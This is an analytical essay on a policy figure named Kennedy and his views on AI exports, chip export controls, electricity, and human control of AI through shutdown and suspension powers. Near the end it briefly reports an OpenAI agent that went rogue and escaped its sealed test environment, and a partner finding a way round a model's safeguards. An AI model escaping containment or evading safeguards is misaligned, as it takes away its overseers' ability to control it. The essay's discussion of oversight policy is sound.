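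Kennedy was less clear about priorities. He named several kinds of country that should come first, including security partners and places with plentiful energy, but he also wanted to reach as many countries as security allowed. When the department next asked about the trade-offs between countries and regions, he answered only "Pass".

When the department invited proposals in spring 2026, Kennedy welcomed the programme as overdue. In *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race* (2026), he argued that the United States could build the best AI and still lose if other countries did not adopt it. By his account, American companies led in the most advanced models and chip design, while China was stronger at selling whole projects that included financing, construction and maintenance. He thought most countries would choose something affordable that worked on their existing networks, which often already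 contained Chinese equipment. He warned that Washington would give up much of the world if it refused to work in countries with such equipment. In *America's AI Problem Isn't Technology—It's Thinking Too Transactionally* (2026), he compared this with rare earths and 5G, where the United States had noticed too late that China was building whole industries and networks.

By June he had turned to a more basic input, electricity. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) argues that electricity now limits AI more than chips do. Kennedy wrote that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and that the wait for a transformer had grown from about two years to four or five. China is the largest maker of transformers and similar equipment. Kennedy wanted faster permits, more nuclear power, and an agreement among allies to make electrical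 equipment outside China.

Unlike many advocates of fast construction, he also took local opposition seriously. He cited a Carnegie Mellon estimate that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average American electricity bill by 8 percent by 2030, and by more than 25 percent in the areas of highest demand. He proposed settling publicly, before construction, who would pay for the grid, how much water a site would use and what the community would get in return. This is close to what he taught in *Shapeholders*, because neighbours can stop a data centre without owning any part of it.

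Kennedy overstated the role of electricity when he ended the essay by saying of power, "It is the race." Electricity may well be the tightest limit in Ohio, where one utility had paused new data centre connections, but China has plenty of it and is short of advanced chips. If power decided the race, the United States would be in a much worse position than Kennedy thinks.

### Do export controls slow China down?

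Kennedy has consistently supported chip controls but has increasingly stressed their limits. In 2024 he said that security had to take priority over the cost of splitting the market, and suggested restricting high-bandwidth memory, which the Commerce Department did that December. He also predicted that the controls would "intensify" China's efforts to build its own chip industry. In January 2025 he stressed that Chinese companies had responded to the shortage by making their models more efficient. That April, in the speech *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025), he again defended the restrictions, using the line often attributed to Lenin about selling the rope for one's own hanging. In April 2026 he wrote that controls "remain necessary" but are "not sufficient".

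Export controls can leave China with less computing power today and also give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. People disagree about which effect is larger.

In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, urged Congress to strengthen controls because smuggling and loopholes had apparently let large quantities of advanced technology reach China. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he treated controls as essential to America's lead. The best reason to agree with him is that China was going to build its own chips anyway. Its government adopted that goal in 2015, seven years before the United States restricted advanced chips, and would be unlikely to drop it just because Nvidia was selling again, so China would have American chips as well as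 its own.

Opponents argue that controls speed up what they are meant to prevent. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* holds that Chinese companies are already adapting their models to domestic chips and plan to export complete systems, and that denying them American chips will make this happen sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that the current rules let key technology leak to China while reducing American companies' incentive to invest. They also say that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up. If so, the quality of Chinese models is partly evidence of leaks and doesn't show that strict controls would fail.

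The evidence supports both sides, though not equally. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the world's most advanced AI chips, and the United States has far more AI data centre capacity than China. The lead in chip design is older than the export controls, but China could catch up more easily if its companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely.

Chinese companies have already trained some of their new models on domestic chips, according to the Asia Society. Kennedy predicted this kind of progress in 2024. But the companies still design most of their models to run on Nvidia chips, which suggests that they cannot yet do without them.

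So far the controls seem to have hurt China more than they have helped it. That could change if Huawei learns to make good chips in large numbers, and nobody can say how far along the company would be without the controls. Kennedy's position fits this evidence fairly well, since he treats controls as a way to gain time and wants the United States to use that time to win customers.

### Would the exports happen anyway?

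In *Give the AI Export Program What It Needs to Win*, which the NYU Development Research Institute featured in 2026, Kennedy and Tatsuya Terazawa, a former Japanese trade official, wrote that companies had put together 78 proposals for the export programme in 90 days, "a remarkable show of private-sector readiness". The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) confirms the number. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying the total was three times the internal estimate.

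But companies have reason to apply for government help with sales they would have made without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil raised this problem in Just Security in June 2026, warning that the programme could be credited with deals that companies would close anyway. They also complained that it named no target markets, and thought that official American branding could put buyers off. France had spent years arguing over whether Microsoft should host its national health data, and finally moved the data to a French company. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted to keep the programme but concentrate it on places where government help would change the result.

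The case for subsidies is strongest in those places. The technology policy think tank ITIF pointed out in *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) that companies may never plan to sell in some countries that matter for security, because there is too little money to be made there. A cheap loan could produce a sale that would not otherwise happen. The Export-Import Bank, the federal export lender, has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Such loans would also address Kennedy's complaint that financing is the main bottleneck, but only if the government decides which countries it most wants to reach, a question he did not answer.

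In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups for the programme, which it had renamed American SI Exports because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups will get priority when they apply for export licences, and that one of them includes Salesforce, a large business software company. Salesforce already sells around the world, which lends some support to the critics, although a faster licence costs taxpayers much less than a loan. Companies could apply for help with particular deals only from 30 November, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026). The programme had no results yet by Kennedy's own test, which is installations won.

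Washington also made American AI harder to sell abroad. In June 2026 the administration told Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 model. A Brookings analysis described this as the administration setting fire to its own export strategy. The restriction lasted only a few weeks, but a government choosing a supplier for the next decade would remember it. Two months earlier, Kennedy had listed "clear and predictable policy signals" among the conditions for success.

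All of this assumes that there is one race and that the United States can win it, and some analysts reject that picture. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises the idea, common among national security officials, of a sprint that ends when one country first builds artificial general intelligence. It predicts a "marathon" instead, in which countries gain by putting AI to use across their economies. Kennedy would probably accept most of this, since he also cares more about adoption than invention. But many countries can do well at once in such a marathon, while Kennedy tends to count any system that China installs as an American loss. In his April 2025 speech he described two digital camps and no room for a third. A year later he was urging American companies to work in countries that already used equipment from both.

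## Human control of AI and the limits of regulation

Kennedy wanted American AI in as many countries as possible, so he also had to say how people would keep it safe. His fullest answer is the paper he sent the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. In it he named five aims: keeping AI under human control, preserving the American lead, working with AI companies to oversee them, limiting the harm to society and democracy, and spreading AI's benefits abroad. Most of the duties he wanted to impose on developers come under the first aim.

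He had ranked his priorities in much the same way a month earlier, in a speech in Paris during an international summit on AI. In the speech, *Preserving the Ideals of the Enlightenment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called human control "the bedrock upon which all else depends". He put defeating China's authoritarian model second, and problems such as bias, privacy and lost jobs third. Vice President JD Vance told the same summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. Kennedy shared Vance's dislike of European regulation but still put human control first.

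### In the loop and on the loop

Kennedy sorted AI by how closely people must supervise it. For high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons and medical AI, he wanted a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the decision. For self-driving cars and AI-assisted finance, he accepted a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself and a person can step in. Low-risk systems could run with minimal supervision.

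A person on the loop needs time to notice a fault, and a driver may have only a second or two. Weapons raise the same problem, and here Kennedy loosened his rule. He wrote that as warfare speeds up, "in the loop" will increasingly mean building human judgment into a system's design rather than having a person step into every decision. But if a weapon fires without a person's approval, humans are at best on the loop, however carefully its designers thought about targets. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue similarly in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI requests approval for a strike, it is already too late. If they are right about the speed of combat, Kennedy's rule for weapons offers less protection than it seems to.

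He was stricter about nuclear weapons. In his December 2025 speech *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*, he said a human must always remain in the loop for nuclear decisions. His example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted a satellite warning of five American missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Petrov had a little time to think and some reason to doubt the machine. Kennedy warned in the same speech that AI could shorten the time for a decision, forge orders from leaders and write the briefings they read. A president who orders a launch because a faulty model reported an attack that wasn't happening is still formally in the loop. Kennedy seems to have recognized this problem, because he also asked for military AI that people can test and audit, and for crisis communication channels between Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

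Kennedy came to expect less from diplomacy during 2025. In March he proposed talks with China and Russia to prevent the misuse of AI in nuclear command, as long as any agreement left American military AI unrestricted. He cited a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In December he called that statement "symbolic, not operational", since it included no verification and no limits on AI in early warning. He also defended the American vote against a UN resolution on the subject, saying that nobody could verify compliance. Verification is a real problem, but a promise to leave launch decisions to people requires each side to give up little, and talks could also produce the crisis channels he wanted. AI was on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

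### A recall power for AI

Kennedy wanted the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department, to lead independent risk assessments of high-risk models. He also called for mandatory shutdown mechanisms that would let operators turn a system off immediately if it departed from its intended function or threatened security. He thought these mattered most in weapons, financial trading, infrastructure and medical diagnosis. If a company's own safeguards failed, he wanted the government to be able to suspend the system until the company corrected it. He compared this last resort to vehicle recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

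He also wanted the government to fund research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. This research matters for his other proposals because an official can't judge whether a company has corrected a model if nobody understands why it failed.

The comparison with recalls is appealing because a regulator can act on a dangerous defect without approving every new car. But American carmakers must also meet binding safety standards and report safety defects they discover to the regulator. Kennedy proposed no such reporting duty for AI companies and did not say whether they would have to submit their models for assessment. Without those duties, the government might learn of a fault only after an accident.

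Shutdown mechanisms have limits too. A bank can stop a trading program with little harm to the public, but a power grid that depends on AI needs a backup to take over when the AI is shut down. Kennedy didn't discuss such backups. A developer also can't switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, since the user controls the copy. Kennedy recognised that people could misuse these models and asked for safeguards, but did not say what they should be.

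### Why bias gets no audit

Kennedy favoured voluntary action on most other harms. He wanted companies to write their own safety frameworks "without heavy-handed government mandates", and to take the lead in protecting privacy and children and labelling AI-generated content. On discrimination, he supported industry efforts to reduce bias while "avoiding costly and restrictive government audits".

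His reason was competition with China. In Paris he said that the European Union's rules had already delayed AI features in Europe and were especially hard on startups. If such rules drove innovation to China, Europe might control its own AI and still lose to an authoritarian model. He preferred initiatives like ROOST, a project launched at the summit to make open-source safety tools. He said it showed how to maintain human control without stifling progress. ROOST was a poor example because it mainly helps online platforms find harmful material, such as images of child abuse. This is valuable, but it would not stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control.

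Kennedy ranked human control of AI and free countries' leadership in it above bias and privacy, arguing that societies could deal with those problems only if they had both. This ranking explains why he mostly reserved mandatory rules for control. But mandatory shutdown mechanisms also cost money and slow companies down, and he never explained why he accepted those burdens but not the cost of a bias audit.

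The line between safety and bias is also hard to draw. If a diagnostic program misses a disease more often in Black patients, it is both biased and unsafe. Under Kennedy's approach, the government could suspend the program, but it might never discover the fault without an audit.

Kennedy did support audits in some cases. In his December 2025 comments on the American AI Exports Program, he wanted federal support to depend partly on whether outsiders could audit a system, and contracts with foreign partners to include audit rights. He proposed nothing similar for Americans denied a job or loan by an AI system.

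The Edelman survey, which he cited again in his March 2025 submission, also raises doubts about voluntary rules. The share of Americans who trusted AI companies had fallen from 50 to 35 percent in five years, while the worldwide share had fallen only from 61 to 53 percent. Kennedy feared that this distrust would weaken American leadership in AI, yet he wanted to leave most safeguards to the companies themselves. The survey doesn't show that regulation would restore trust, but promises from distrusted companies seem even less likely to.

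### Too weak or too strong?

People who want binding duties would intervene earlier than Kennedy would. MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is safe and effective before a company may sell it, whereas a recall usually comes after the sale.

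An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports Tegmark's side. The company said that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test. The National Interest (2026) objected that people had made this possible by lowering the model's safety limits, designing the sealed environment it escaped from and giving it a tool that could reach the internet. A reviewer could have questioned each of these decisions beforehand. Kennedy's suspension power would have come too late, because the escape happened during testing. A rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied either. But the FDA also oversees drug trials, and an AI regulator could inspect tests in the same way.

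Critics on the other side think that even the powers Kennedy proposes would do harm, because companies will hesitate to build their business on a model that an official can switch off without warning. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, accept that many Americans are worried, citing a poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But they argue that proposals for "kill switches" leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Kennedy's proposal has the same weakness. It covers "serious safety or security risks" but sets no standard of evidence, time limit or right of appeal.

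Customers who fear a shutdown can also switch to Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot turn off when customers run them on their own computers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, these models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and many of its users probably chose these models because they were cheap.

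Both objections support adding rules to Kennedy's plan. If companies had to report serious faults and the government had to publish its grounds for a suspension, officials would know more and companies could better predict what the government would do. The rules would still cost companies money, but an improvised shutdown could cost them more.

### What Washington did

Like Kennedy's submission, the Action Plan of July 2025 backed research on interpretability and control, government testing of advanced models for national security risks, and exports of complete AI systems. It did not include the mandatory shutdown mechanisms or suspension power he had proposed. The White House had received more than 10,000 responses, many with similar ideas, so the overlap is not evidence that Kennedy influenced the plan. In June, the administration had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety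 Institute.

In June 2026 the government in effect suspended two models anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models down for everyone (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

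Officials said a trusted partner had found a way around the models' safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic disputed this. The think tank CEPA reported that the partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also competes with it. The White House called the ban "a last resort", the term Kennedy had used for his suspension power. But earlier in June Trump had signed an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Critics saw the ban as licensing in effect.

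The shutdown lasted 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blamed the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and the lack of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem. Kennedy's submission would have partly addressed this. An expert institute would have assessed the models, and any suspension could have targeted the fault, regardless of users' nationality. But he set no threshold for acting, so the government and Anthropic could still have disagreed about whether the fault was serious enough to warrant action.

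The bill closest to Kennedy's proposals is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). That gives officials a more specific trigger than Kennedy did, though they would still have to decide what counts as risky. In late November Lieu was still trying to get the bill through before the new Congress, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*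 (2026).

Other measures were closer to Kennedy's preference for cooperation. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Illinois went further with a law that will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law concerns the safety of the most powerful models, so Kennedy's objection to bias audits does not show whether he would support it.

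### From safety to deployment

By then, Kennedy's own writing had turned to infrastructure. In *AI Is Infrastructure, Not Software*, published in February 2026, he wrote that safety standards and evaluations "matter" but "do not determine deployment capacity". In an essay published on 30 June, he said that questions about safety, bias and privacy were "no longer enough" and turned to electricity. The essay did not mention the restrictions on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted that day.

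His website shows the same change. His page *AI Governance & Leadership* still lists keeping humans in control among its aims, but the AI work it features dates from 2025 or earlier. A newer page, *The AI Stack*, includes governance as one of six layers needed to deploy AI and describes it in terms of export controls, regulation, standards and compliance. The publications that the NYU Development Research Institute lists for his initiative in 2026 deal mainly with exports, power, finance and the workforce, and none has AI safety in its title.

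Kennedy had put human control first because he thought everything else depended on it. The events of June and July 2026 gave him much better evidence for a suspension power with clear rules than he had in 2025, but his main published work of 2026 did not take up the subject. An essay about power lines does not have to discuss rogue AI, and he has not withdrawn his earlier proposals.
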